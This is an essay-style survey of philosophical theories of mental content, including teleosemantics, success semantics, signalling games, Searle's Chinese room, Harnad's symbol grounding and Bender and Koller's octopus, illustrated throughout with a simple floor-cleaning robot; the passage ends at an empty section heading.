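Teleosemantics holds that a state's content depends on functions of the kind biologists use to distinguish working properly from malfunctioning. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helps to explain why animals have hearts, so pumping is its function and the noise is a side effect. Marc Artiga's *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* (2020) gives the definition that most teleosemantic theories use: a trait's function is the effect that explains why selection recently favoured traits of that type. A thing can fail to perform its function, which leaves room for error. Besides biological evolution, some versions allow functions to come from learning or from selection among connections in a growing brain.

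This could work for the floor robot if its controller were evolved instead of programmed. Engineers would start with a thousand randomly wired controllers, keep those that clean the most floor, make altered copies of them and repeat. After many rounds, most of the survivors might have a bit that the bumper sets and that makes the robot back up and turn. The bit would be common because it got earlier robots away from walls. Grit in the bumper would have done nothing to spread it, so a 1 caused by grit would be an error. A strict critic might say that the meaning is still derived, because the engineers chose to reward clean floors. But the engineers needn't have known that the bit existed, so they can hardly have given it its content the way a programmer does by naming a variable. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, extend this reasoning to language models and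 argue that training on human feedback can supply the required history.

Dretske adopted the idea that a state's function fixes its content, but found that function alone doesn't settle it. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, which is down where they live, away from oxygen that would kill them. If we hold a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. This is an error if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free water, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Selection favoured both, because the magnets indicated oxygen-free water by indicating the field's direction. Dretske then proposed that only a creature that can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing has states with a definite content, because there is no fixed list of nearer causes that the state could represent instead. The philosopher Barry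 Loewer objected that the list is complete once the creature dies and stops learning.

### What the frog's state means

Philosophers usually discuss this problem using the example of a frog, which shoots out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. Most of what it catches is nutritious, but it will also snap at a dark pellet thrown by an experimenter. Whether its visual state is mistaken when it snaps at the pellet depends on what the state means.

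| What triggers the state | "Food" | "Fly" | "Small dark moving thing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fly | true | true | true |
| A small beetle that the frog can digest | true | false | true |
| A dark pellet | false | false | true |
| An experimenter's hand, in a frog with brain damage | false | false | false |

Fodor argued that evolution can't settle whether a frog's internal state means "fly" or "small, dark, moving thing". Suppose that all the flies in the frog's pond are small, dark, moving things, and vice versa. Snapping at flies is then exactly as useful as snapping at small, dark, moving things. We can describe the state's function either way, so if function fixed content, the content would depend on which description we chose.

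Millikan looks at the system that uses the state, which she calls its consumer. In the frog, this is the mechanism for catching prey. The state's content depends on what had to be true when using the state helped such mechanisms survive and spread in the past. Snapping helped only when there was food in front of the frog, so the state means "frog food" rather than light on the retina, darkness or movement. A state can have this content even if it is often wrong, as long as it was right often enough to be useful.

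The standard objection is that this makes the content too specific. Snapping didn't help when the fly carried a disease or when a crow was nearby, so perhaps the state means "food that is not infected, with no crow about". Millikan replies that the frog's eyes receive no information about infections or crows, so its visual system can't have the function of producing states that match such conditions. The reply is sensible, but it lets what produces the state help fix the state's content, and Millikan had earlier called production irrelevant.

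The philosopher Karen Neander bases the meaning of a perceptual state on how it is produced: the state represents whatever the system was selected to respond to by producing it. The frog's visual system responds to size, darkness and movement. It isn't sensitive to nutrition, and selection can't favour a sensitivity that no ancestor had. So the state means something like "small dark moving thing", and a pellet that fits that description makes it true. Frogs can still make mistakes on this account, as when frogs with damage to the thalamus try to catch an experimenter's hand or their own limbs. Neander adds a second condition to rule out the content "pattern of light on the retina". The system was selected to respond to the light as a means of responding to the object, not the reverse, so the state represents the object.

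Artiga and Martínez defend "fly", or something close to it, as the content of the frog's state, because the natural kind explains why the visible features and the nutrition occur together. Karl Bergman, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests instead that the content is harmlessly indeterminate, much as the meanings of vague words are, which would also explain why experts still disagree.

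Neander's choice fits better with how scientists explain vision, which begins with the surface features of things, while Millikan's better explains why frogs have the state at all. Paul Pietroski tested Millikan's account with invented animals called kimu, which evolve a liking for red and so climb a hill each morning to see the sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, which is the only reason the trait spreads. On Millikan's theory, their brain state means "no snorf here", although a kimu may never have seen a snorf and would run towards a red flag in the middle of a pack of them. Millikan accepts this result. It is hard to believe as an account of what the kimu see, but easier to believe of a state that only sends them uphill.

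The trained robot's bit is a state of that simpler kind, and the two theories differ over it in the same way. A heavy curtain may press the bumper even though the robot could have pushed through it. The bumper can't detect whether things will give way, so on Neander's account the bit means roughly "solid thing in front", which is true of the curtain. On Millikan's account it means "way blocked", which is false in this case. On both accounts the bit is in error when grit triggers it, a result that the bit's internal role alone could not give.

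### The part that response plays

On accounts like Millikan's, what a system does with a state helps to fix what the state means. David Papineau, who developed such a theory at about the same time, illustrates this in *Teleosemantics* with the alarm calls of vervet monkeys, which run into trees at one call, look up at another and look down at a third. He argues that each call represents the circumstance in which the behaviour it prompts would help the monkeys survive, namely the presence of a leopard, an eagle or a snake. He gives a success-based account of beliefs, in which their content depends on whether the resulting actions satisfy desires.

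Shea's theory combines both approaches. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it holds that a system represents something when its internal states correlate with the world or mirror the world's structure, and the system uses this correlation or match to produce some outcome. The outcome must be robust, meaning that the system produces it in response to different inputs and in different conditions. Usually, selection, learning or the system's own survival must also have stabilised the outcome, though Shea allows functions that come from a designer. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes is not robust enough, while one that also responds to light just passes. By that standard, our floor robot with its single bumper probably represents nothing, but a Roomba that can detect a wall by touch or by light might just qualify.

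Shea argues that such a system's contents explain patterns in its behaviour that a description of the chain of local causes would leave out. In one of his examples, a rat reaches the same place by a short route, a long one or a detour, depending on what is in the way. Salay (2021), in *How Reductive Analyses Are Confused and How to Fix Them*, objects that Shea compares explanations based on content only with very fine-grained causal ones. Theories that treat the animal and its surroundings as one dynamical system might explain the same patterns without mentioning content.

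### Swampman

On most of these accounts, past responses fix a state's content. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined a being with no past, now known as Swampman. Particles collide by accident and form an exact physical copy of Davidson. Swampman talks as Davidson would, and Davidson's friends can't tell the difference. But neither evolution nor learning has shaped any part of Swampman, so on the historical theories his states have no functions and no content. This means he has no beliefs and doesn't even see the room he is in. Most people find this conclusion very hard to accept.

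Millikan and Neander reply that the intuition that Swampman has thoughts is natural but wrong. Chemistry showed that nothing but H₂O could be water, though it was natural to suppose otherwise in 1700. In the same way, having content may turn out to require a history, as being somebody's offspring does. Papineau replies that Swampman might have thoughts, but that teleosemantics is a theory of what thoughts are in the actual world, which has no Swampmen. Peter Schulte objects that a theory meant to reduce content to selection can't allow content without selection, even as a possibility.

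Machines make Papineau's reply harder to defend, because a swamp robot would be easy to make. For each of four situations, the floor robot's machine table gives one of three actions and a new value for the bit, so there are 6⁴ = 1,296 possible tables. A program that filled in tables at random would produce the floor robot's table about once in 1,300 attempts. The resulting robot would clean as well as the trained one, yet on a strictly historical theory its bit would mean nothing.

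Some theorists instead define function without appeal to history. Bence Nanay holds that a trait has the function of doing something if doing it *would* contribute to the organism's fitness, so Swampman's eyes have a function from the start. Critics have attacked this theory, and it is unclear how to apply it to a floor robot, which has no fitness to improve.

### Things that don't exist

Other theories in this family have trouble explaining thoughts about things that don't exist. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm argued that a physical relation can hold only between things that exist. If the sun shines on a garden, the sun and the garden both exist, but Billy can love Santa even though there is no Santa. William Lycan, in a passage on Lancaster University's *The causal-historical approach to how machine states may get meaning*, says that any successful causal theory must account for reference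 to non-existent things without assuming that the thinker's other attitudes already have content.

One reply is that causal theories state only sufficient conditions, so UNICORN may get its meaning some other way. This is reasonable for numbers, which cause nothing, but it seems ad hoc for unicorns, which would cause thoughts if they existed. Another reply is that there could be a law that unicorns cause "unicorn" thoughts even if no unicorn ever lives. But laws relate properties, so this doesn't help with an individual such as Vulcan, the planet that some nineteenth-century astronomers believed lay inside Mercury's orbit. It also doesn't help with perpetual motion machines, because the laws of physics rule them out, and there can hardly be a law about what they would cause.

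Millikan's theory can partly account for new concepts. An octopus can produce a camouflage pattern that no octopus has produced before, and the pattern still has the function of hiding the animal because the mechanism that produces it has that function. A mechanism for learning concepts could likewise give a new concept a function. However, unlike the octopus's pattern, which has a real seabed to match, the concept VULCAN has nothing to match because the planet does not exist.

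The most promising reply is that symbols for things that don't exist are compounds of symbols for things that do. UNICORN would consist of symbols for a horse, a horn and the relation between them, each with its own link to the world. A perpetual motion machine is an especially good candidate, because its name already lists most of the parts. But the links to machines, motion and time don't fix the meaning, since the same parts could make up the thought that machines have always been in motion. They make up a thought about a machine that never stops because of how the system combines them and what it would infer from the result, and those are facts about the symbol's role.

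## Accounts that define meaning by successful response

Success-based accounts define what a state means by the conditions under which the actions it causes succeed, so they use both the state's effects and its relation to the world. They go back to a paragraph that Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, wrote about a chicken in *Facts and Propositions* (Ramsey and Moore, 1927).

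A chicken that has had unpleasant experiences with a certain kind of caterpillar no longer eats it. Ramsey thought we could say that the chicken believes these caterpillars are poisonous, and mean only that it behaves in this way. Avoiding the caterpillars is useful if they are poisonous, but if they are harmless the chicken misses a meal. Ramsey suggested that any actions that are useful if and only if *p* might count as a belief that *p*. The belief would then be true if *p*, that is, if the actions are useful.

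For our floor robot, backing up and turning is useful when something blocks the way and wastes time when the floor is clear. By Ramsey's test the bit therefore means "obstacle ahead", and a 1 caused by grit is false. The theories based on selection gave the same result, but Ramsey's test needs a standard of usefulness rather than a history. For a chicken the obvious standard is staying alive, while for the robot it is presumably a clean floor, which matters only to its owner.

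### Whyte's principle

Ramsey set aside beliefs like the chicken's because he was more interested in beliefs that people express in words. In 1990 the philosopher Jamie Whyte extended the idea to all beliefs, in a theory now known as success semantics. *Success semantics* (Nanay, 2012) quotes his principle. A belief and a desire together cause an action, and the belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that the action fulfils the desire. If you want cookies and believe they are in the cupboard, you will go to the cupboard, and you will get cookies if that is where they are. If you want to keep a child away from them, the same belief will make you lock the cupboard, which also works if the cookies are inside.

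Since the principle explains beliefs by way of desires, Whyte also had to explain what makes a desire a desire for one thing rather than another. He held that a basic desire is for whatever ends the desire and reinforces the behaviour that produced that result. Reinforcement is needed because, as *Whyte on Desire Fulfilment Conditions* observes, a pint of sour milk can end a desire for food without encouraging anyone to drink it again when next hungry. This account still gives the wrong answer for someone who wants real cherries but is equally satisfied by good imitations, so Whyte also required that the satisfaction would survive any improvement in the person's senses. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi objected that we can't tell what counts as an improvement until we know what the person wants.

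### True beliefs and failed actions

A true belief can lead to failure if other beliefs are false. If you rightly believe the cookies are in the cupboard but are wrong about where the cupboard is, you won't find them. The usual reply treats beliefs like unknowns in simultaneous equations. The same belief combines with different beliefs to cause different actions, so we can compare those actions to work out what the belief contributes to each.

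Robert Brandom, another philosopher, pointed out in 1994 that an action can fail even if all the beliefs behind it are true. The cupboard may be locked, and you may never have thought about the lock. Whyte answered that we act partly on a further belief, that nothing will get in the way. Nanay argues that this doesn't help, however we define the extra belief:

- It may be a belief that we need in order to be motivated. But to set off for the kitchen, you only have to lack the belief that the cupboard is locked, which is different from believing that it is open. People also act when they think they have only a chance of success, and the truth of that thought guarantees nothing.
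- It may be whatever belief guarantees success once the others are true. Whyte's principle is then true by definition and tells us nothing.

González de Prado Salas (2018), in *Still Unsuccessful*, thinks this last charge is too quick, because we could still learn something by comparing different actions, but he objects that the comparison never ends. Suppose a cook believes the water in a pot is boiling. Cooking fresh pasta in it works only if the water is boiling and the pasta isn't rotten. We can eliminate the pasta condition by considering another action, using the water to calibrate a thermometer to 100 °C. But very low air pressure would spoil both actions, and so would somebody knocking over the pot. However many actions we compare, they may share some further condition, so the theory doesn't rule out that the belief means "the water is boiling and nobody is about to knock over the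 pot".

The problem is worse for animals and young children, who do fewer things with each belief, and worst for the robot. A 1 in its bit causes only one action, backing up and turning, so we have no other action to compare it with. That action works only if something blocks the way, the wheels grip, the battery has charge and there is space behind the robot. On Whyte's principle, the bit means that all four conditions hold, so a 1 is false whenever the floor is too slippery for the wheels to grip.

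The philosopher Simon Blackburn drops the guarantee of success. He holds that a state refers to a thing if, when actions based on the state succeed, something about that thing typically helps explain why. The robot gets out of a corner partly because of where the wall is, but also because its wheels grip. González de Prado Salas doubts that there is a principled way to leave the wheels out of the explanation, since what belongs in an explanation depends on what the person asking wants to know.

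### Nanay's retreat to simple states

Nanay limits the theory to "pragmatic representations", the states that immediately guide an action. He argues that these aren't beliefs, citing a museum exhibit where visitors throw a basketball while wearing goggles that shift everything to the left. They miss at first and then adapt. When they take the goggles off, they miss again, although they can see where the basket is. Practice then corrects their aim without changing their beliefs.

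On this account, such a state is correct under the condition that makes its action more likely to succeed, whatever else is in the person's mind. An apple might explode when you touch it, but you are still more likely to grasp it if you have its position, size and weight right. The account seems to suit the robot's bit, which guides one action without any accompanying beliefs.

However, too many conditions make an action more likely to succeed. González de Prado Salas imagines a frog in the northern hemisphere that shoots its tongue at a target. The frog is more likely to succeed if the target is in the northern hemisphere than if it isn't. It is also more likely to succeed if the target is slightly to the right of where it aims than if it is somewhere else in the universe, since a gust of wind might push the tongue that way. If we choose the condition that raises the probability most, that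 condition will again include the absence of obstacles, because the frog does best if the target is exactly where it aims and there is no wind or falling leaf. For the robot, "obstacle ahead" raises the probability of success more than "obstacle somewhere in the room" but less than "obstacle ahead, and the wheels grip".

### Whether content can still explain success

We often say that people succeed because their beliefs are true. *Practical Success and the Nature of Truth* notes that success semantics reverses this explanation by using the success of actions to explain the truth of beliefs. In 1996 the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith objected that such theories link content too closely to success for content to explain success. *Representational Content and the Keys to Success* replies that content can explain success, but only if we accept a theory of this kind.

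The objection has some force against the bare statement that the chicken did well because its belief was true. On Ramsey's definition, this means little more than that the chicken did well because the condition for doing well held. But it is informative to name the condition and say that the chicken did well because the caterpillar was poisonous, since the caterpillar might have been harmless.

### Signalling games

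These theories are vague about what success is and which conditions matter for it. A signalling game specifies both by listing the possible situations and giving every outcome a number. The philosopher David Lewis introduced such games in 1969 to explain how signs could have conventional meanings. Planer and Godfrey-Smith, in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*, illustrate these games with the lantern code of the American Revolution. The sexton of a Boston church sees how the British army is coming and hangs one lantern if it is coming by land and two if by sea. Paul Revere sees only the lanterns and prepares the defences accordingly.

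A game of this kind has four parts:

- **States:** the ways the world might be, each with a probability.
- **Signals:** a sender observes the state and chooses a signal.
- **Acts:** a receiver observes only the signal and chooses an act.
- **Payoffs:** each combination of state and act earns the sender and the receiver a certain amount.

The simplest interesting game has two equally likely states, two signals and two acts. Both players earn 1 if the receiver does act 1 in state 1 or act 2 in state 2, and nothing otherwise. In *An adaptationist criterion for signal meaning*, Franke lists four possible rules for the sender and four for the receiver, which makes sixteen combinations. Only two earn the payoff every time, and Lewis called them signalling systems. In one, the sender uses signal A for state 1 and B for state 2, and the receiver responds to A with act 1 and to B with act 2. The other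 is the same with A and B swapped. Both are Nash equilibria, meaning neither player can do better by changing only their own rule. The combination in which the sender always sends A and the receiver always does act 1 is also a Nash equilibrium, but it earns the payoff only half the time.

Lewis assumed rational players who know each other's aims. The philosopher Brian Skyrms later showed that natural selection or trial-and-error learning can also produce signalling systems, so the players don't need minds. They can also be parts of one organism. Planer and Godfrey-Smith caution that not every causal chain has a sender and a receiver, but suggest that memory can be a message from an earlier stage of an organism to a later one. The robot's bit fits this description fairly well, since the bumper sets it at one step and the motor control reads it at the next.

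### Instructions and reports

Lewis gave each signal two meanings, as Franke explains. Its indicative meaning is the set of states in which the sender sends it, and its imperative meaning is the set of acts it triggers. In the first signalling system, signal A means both "state 1 holds" and "do act 1".

The instruction depends only on the receiver's rule, and the report only on the sender's. If the sender swapped the two signals and the receiver kept its rule, A would still mean "do act 1", but it would now report state 2, and every act would be wrong. The receiver's response to a signal therefore determines only the instruction, which is why the bit's role inside the robot best supported "back up and turn". To find the report, we can look at when the sender sends the signal, or use Ramsey's method and ask in which state the payoffs make act 1 worth doing.

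Since every signal in a signalling system has both meanings, something else must make some signals mainly instructions. Lewis thought it was a matter of discretion. A signal is a report if the receiver has more freedom in deciding what to do about it, and an instruction if the sender has more freedom in deciding when to send it. Chen (2025), in *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives*, reviews later proposals, including a game by Kevin Zollman with two receivers who must do different things. We can picture the receivers as the motors of a robot that turns by driving its two wheels in opposite directions:

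- The sender might send both motors the same signal, A for an obstacle on the left and B for one on the right, with each motor having its own rule for responding. The signal shows where the obstacle is, but not which way a given wheel will turn. Zollman counts it as a report.
- The sender might instead send A to whichever wheel should go forwards and B to the other. Each signal shows which way that wheel will turn, but by itself it doesn't show where the obstacle is. Zollman counts it as an instruction.

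Chen objects that neither version contains a report and an instruction about the same thing, like "the door is closed" and "close the door". In his own game, signals have two parts. One tracks a feature of the world, and the other marks whether the receiver can act at once or must first check something the sender can't see. By this standard, the robot's 1 is closer to an instruction, because the robot backs up and turns regardless of the bumper's state by then.

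### Skyrms's measure

Skyrms measures how much a signal reports about each state by comparing the state's probability given the signal with its probability beforehand:

log₂ [P(state | signal) / P(state)]

The result is positive if the signal makes the state more likely, negative if it makes the state less likely, and zero if it makes no difference. Suppose our robot is in a cluttered room, where something blocks its way half the time (state 1) and the floor ahead is clear the other half (state 2). The bit is 1 with probability 0.9 in state 1 and, because of grit, with probability 0.2 in state 2.

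- The probability that the bit is 1 is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55.
- Given a 1, the probability of state 1 is 0.45/0.55 = 9/11, or about 0.82. The probability of state 2 is 0.10/0.55 = 2/11, or about 0.18.
- For state 1, the measure is log₂(0.818/0.5), or about +0.71.
- For state 2, it is log₂(0.182/0.5), or about −1.46.

For Skyrms, the content of the 1 is the whole list, ⟨+0.71, −1.46⟩. Averaging such figures over all states and signals gives the mutual information that Armstrong's definition uses. A state that the signal rules out gets minus infinity, and a signal has what Skyrms calls propositional content, such as "state 1 holds", only if it rules out a state. Our 1 rules out neither state, so it has no propositional content. The receiver's response affects neither these figures nor the mutual information.

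### Why information alone cannot make a signal false

Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, accept that signals carry information in this sense but argue that we need a second kind of content to explain false signals. A signal is false if its content excludes the state that holds. Informational content faces the disjunction problem again here, because if a sender ever sends the signal in state 2, that state has a nonzero probability given the signal, so the signal's informational content doesn't exclude it.

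For Skyrms, a signal carries misinformation when it raises the probability of a state that doesn't hold or lowers the probability of the one that does. Shea and colleagues reply that this also happens when nobody is misled. In one of Skyrms's games, the sender uses the same signal for states 1 and 2, and the receiver responds with a compromise act that earns it 8 in either state, while the best act for each state would earn 10. Whichever of the two states holds, the signal also raises the probability of the other, and Skyrms calls this deception. Shea and colleagues call it withholding information, because the receiver acts on the true information that one of the two states holds.

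Fireflies are a clearer case of deception. Females of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flashes of *Photinus* females and eat the males that come. Franke describes a game that works roughly like this. In the version below, each pair lists the sender's payoff first.

| State | Probability | If the male approaches | If he stays away | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mate | 2/5 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | flash |
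| Neither | 2/5 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | no flash |
| Predator | 1/5 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | flash |

A flash raises the probability of a mate from 2/5 to 2/3 and the probability of a predator from 1/5 to 1/3. Skyrms's measure is about +0.74 for both, so the flash is as much evidence for a predator as for a mate, and the information alone doesn't show that the predator's flash is the false one.

The functional content that Shea and colleagues define depends on payoffs. A signal has it only if some selection process keeps the senders' and receivers' rules in place, and only if the receiver responds differently to at least one other signal. We then calculate it as follows:

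1. Find the baseline, which is what each player would earn on average if the receiver ignored all signals and always did whichever single act served it best.
2. Keep only the states in which the response to the signal earns both players more than their baselines.
3. For each of these states, take the smaller of the two players' gains and multiply it by the probability of the state given the signal.
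4. Scale the results so that they add up to 1.

Without signals, the male firefly would do best to stay away, which earns him 3/5 on average and the sender 2/5. Approaching a flash earns both players more than this, 1 each, if it comes from a mate, but the male gets nothing if it comes from a predator. The functional content of the flash is therefore "mate", and the predator's flash is false. Shea and colleagues get a similar result for low-quality males that sometimes give the costly display of high-quality ones. In their example, a displaying male is equally likely to be either kind, but mating benefits both sides only if he is high-quality, so the display means "high quality".

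The definition has some awkward results. Another of their games has three equally likely states but only two signals, and the receiver responds to the first signal with an act that earns both players 7 in state 1 and 4 in state 2. The baseline is also 4, so by the definition the signal's content is just "state 1", and the signal is false in state 2. Nobody is misled, though, and Shea and colleagues don't list this among their cases of falsehood. If the act earned 4.1 in state 2, the content would be "state 1 or state 2" and the signal would be true. In other games, costly signals track the states perfectly but have no functional content, because both players do worse than they would without signals. Shea and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a more local baseline might help.

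Planer and Godfrey-Smith would keep both kinds of content. They hold that once we have described what the sender and receiver do, what their behaviour achieves and why it persists, no further fact makes one relation between sign and world *the* meaning. This is reasonable for explaining how a signalling system works. But anyone who wants to know whether a particular signal is false still has to choose between the two kinds of content, because the predator's flash is false on only one of them.

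### What payoffs add to the robot's bit

Suppose that in the cluttered room the robot earns 1 point for turning when something blocks the way, 1 point for driving on when the floor is clear, and 0 otherwise. If it ignored the bit, it would earn 0.5 on average. Turning when the bit is 1 earns 1 point if there is an obstacle and 0 if there is only grit. If some selection process keeps the robot's rules in place, the functional content of a 1 bit is "obstacle ahead", and the two in eleven 1 bits that grit causes are false. Mutual information could never favour "obstacle ahead" over "bumper pressed", but payoffs can, because the bumper is pressed whether the cause is a wall or grit, while turning is worth doing only for a wall.

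A toy could have exactly the same machine table as the robot but be used in a game where players score whenever it turns round after its bumper goes in. Turning round then counts as success whether or not anything blocks the way, so the toy's 1 means "bumper pressed", and a 1 caused by grit is true. The robot and the toy respond to their bits in the same way, and the bits differ in meaning only because different outcomes count as success.

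Payoffs therefore supply the standard of correctness that a four-line machine table lacks. In an evolved controller, the payoffs come from selection. But if somebody simply programmed the robot, only a dissatisfied engineer or customer would get a bad rule changed, and the meaning of the robot's bit then looks derived again.

The content also depends on which states we include in the game. If we divide "obstacle ahead" into cases where the wheels grip and cases where they slip, turning succeeds only when they grip, and the content of the 1 becomes "obstacle ahead, and the wheels grip". We could also divide the states by battery charge and by the space behind the robot. These same conditions caused problems for Whyte's account, and the simpler game avoids those problems only because we left the conditions out.

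## The symbol-grounding objection and its thought experiments

Each of the theories so far allows that some machine could have states with content of their own. According to the symbol-grounding objection, a machine that only manipulates symbols can't have such states, however well it responds, because nothing connects its symbols to what they are about. The best-known arguments for this are thought experiments about a room, a dictionary and an octopus. They are easy to confuse. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), for example, combines the first two by putting the dictionary in the room with the man. But the arguments have different conclusions, and a good reply to one may not work against the others.

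### Searle's room

In the 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burned to a crisp and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. These programs could answer that the man didn't eat the hamburger, although the story never mentions this. Some researchers held that such a program literally understood the story, a view the philosopher John Searle called "strong AI".

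Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, imagines that he is alone in a locked room with three batches of Chinese writing, which he can't tell from Japanese, and some rules in English. The rules tell him how to match symbols by their shapes and which ones to hand back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the batches "a script", "a story" and "questions", and they call what he hands back "answers". Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions about stories in English, and those he understands perfectly well. We can set out the argument like this:

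1. If running the right program is enough for understanding Chinese, then there is understanding of Chinese wherever that program runs.
2. The program runs in the room, where Searle carries it out by hand.
3. Searle doesn't understand Chinese.
4. If Searle doesn't understand Chinese, nothing else in the room does.
5. So running the right program isn't enough for understanding Chinese.

Hardly anyone claims that Searle would understand Chinese. The systems reply, which he heard at Berkeley, denies premise 4. On this view, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, scratch paper and stores of symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese.

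Searle answers that he could memorize all of this and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word. A defender may say that his head would contain two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. Searle replies that the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". He adds that if inputs, outputs and a program between them were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand too, since we can describe digestion as information processing.

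Having the man memorize the rules probably doesn't answer the systems reply. It works only if a person must understand whatever a part of him understands, which a defender of the reply will deny. The man can't settle the matter by introspection either. If his English and Chinese subsystems share no information, he would report in English that he understood nothing, whether or not the Chinese subsystem understood. The stomach example is a problem for anyone who thinks that running any program is enough for understanding, but role theorists require a particular role, and nothing in digestion has the role of "hamburger".

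The robot reply, from Yale, is to put the computer inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs. Searle points out that this gives up the claim that running a program is enough, since it adds causal relations with the world. He then takes the computer's place inside the robot. He now receives some symbols from the camera and sends out others that move the legs, but he doesn't know this. He concludes that the robot has no states about anything, and that following the rules gives him none either.

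We could do the same to the floor robot by replacing its chip with a tiny clerk, who keeps a 0 or a 1 on a slate, consults the four-line table and passes a mark to the motors. The clerk may never have heard of walls, but the slate still changes when the robot hits one, and the robot still gets clear of it. If the robot evolved, the same history still explains its table. So the 1 on the slate can mean "obstacle ahead" on Millikan's account, or by the payoffs of a signalling game, whether or not the clerk knows it.

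Searle's answer is thus a strong objection to the claim that a robot understands, but a much weaker one to the claim that its states have content. He also rejects the second claim, writing that a computer's symbols "don't symbolize anything" and that any meaning they appear to have is in the minds of programmers and users. In other words, their meaning is derived, but the man's failure to understand Chinese doesn't establish that.

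Searle also applies the argument to simulated brains. He imagines opening and shutting valves in a system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain, and argues that he would still understand no Chinese. He accepts that machines can think, since he counts brains as machines, but he holds that thinking depends on the causal powers of brains. Other physical systems might share those powers, but no program could supply them by itself.

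### Harnad's dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1990) treats Searle's room as one example of a narrower problem. He asks how the meaning of a machine's symbols could be intrinsic to the machine, when it seems to depend on our interpretation, like the meaning of words in a book.

His own example is a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Learning Chinese from it as a second language would be very hard but perhaps possible, since cryptologists do something similar with the help of a first language and their knowledge of the world. Learning it as a first language would be impossible, he thinks, because each entry would lead only to more meaningless marks. Adding the whole of Chinese literature wouldn't help. His argument runs roughly as follows:

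1. Someone who has only the dictionary can connect its symbols only to one another.
2. Symbols can't get meaning just from connections to other symbols that have none.
3. A purely symbolic machine is in the same position as this person.
4. So its symbols have no meaning of their own.

*How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) supports the first premise by proving that circular definitions prevent anyone from learning a whole dictionary from definitions alone. Role theorists deny the second premise. Block, for example, learned "force", "mass" and "acceleration" together, each partly through the others, though he already had a language to connect them to.

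Defenders of symbolic AI, such as Fodor, say that a machine's symbols get their meaning when we connect the machine to the world "in the right way". Harnad replies that finding the right way is practically the whole problem of cognition. We can't solve it by plugging a camera into a finished program, because the hard part is picking out the things the symbols refer to.

Harnad's objection is narrower than Searle's. He thinks the problem matters for models of the mind, but that an automated dictionary can do its job well with borrowed meanings. He also limits the problem to symbol systems, which combine arbitrary tokens by explicit rules that depend only on the tokens' shapes. This definition excludes neural networks, and also the floor robot, because its bit doesn't combine with anything.

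Harnad now applies the objection to language models, although they are neural networks. *Afterthoughts on grounding prompted by DeepSeek* (2025), a post on his blog, includes a chatbot's summary of his case, according to which predicting the next word is manipulating symbols without any sensory contact with what they mean. This may be consistent with his earlier position, because the networks he discussed in 1990 were to learn from the projections of objects on the senses, whereas a language model that learns only from text receives only symbols.

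### Bender and Koller's octopus

Searle and Harnad consider a machine that somebody has already built, whereas the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), ask what a machine could learn. They distinguish meaning from form, which is any observable realization of language, such as marks or sounds. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (*e*, *i*). Each pair matches an expression *e* with a communicative intent *i* that a speaker can use it to convey, such as wanting someone to open a window. To understand an expression is to get from *e* to *i*.

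In Bender and Koller's story, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and exchange messages by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it answers "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did. Then a bear attacks A, who has only a few sticks and begs for advice, but the octopus can't give any.

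The argument behind the story is:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and something outside language.
2. A system that learns only by predicting text observes only expressions.
3. Nobody can learn a relation by observing only one side of it.
4. So a system that learns only by predicting text can't learn meaning.

Role theorists reject the first premise, as Piantadosi and Hill do when they argue for meaning without reference. The second premise is true by definition of the systems Bender and Koller discuss, but not of every system now called a language model. Bender and Koller accept that a system might learn some meaning from data that mark, for instance, whether one sentence follows from another. Training on human feedback presumably also gives a system something to learn from besides predicting text.

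Another of Bender and Koller's examples shows the dispute over the third premise most clearly. Suppose we train a model on all the Java programs on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, without showing it a program running. They think it would be absurd to expect the model to execute a program. Colleagues objected that code on GitHub includes unit tests, which pair inputs with their expected outputs. Bender and Koller agree that a model could learn from these tests, but only if its developer had equipped it to recognize and interpret them.

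It isn't clear why the model would need that help, since the expected outputs are part of the text it has to predict, and one good way to predict them is to work out what the programs do. So one side of a relation can contain a good deal of evidence about the other. The example is favourable, though, because a program's output, unlike a coconut, can itself be text.

Bender and Koller also predict that the octopus will eventually give itself away. In 2019 they tried a plea about a bear on GPT-2, an early language model, which produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Coelho Mollo and Millière observed that by 2023 models often gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult.

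Gubelmann (2024), in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, explains how an octopus could do the same if it also listened to two other islanders who are experts at fighting off bears with sticks and talk about nothing else. It could then give A excellent advice without ever having seen a stick. Most people know what sticks are but would be no help against a bear. The octopus's failure was therefore poor evidence that it hadn't learned meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière drop the prediction that the octopus will fail and suppose that the islanders may never notice the switch, which leaves only the question of whether the octopus's word "coconut" refers to coconuts.

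### Icons, categories and zebras

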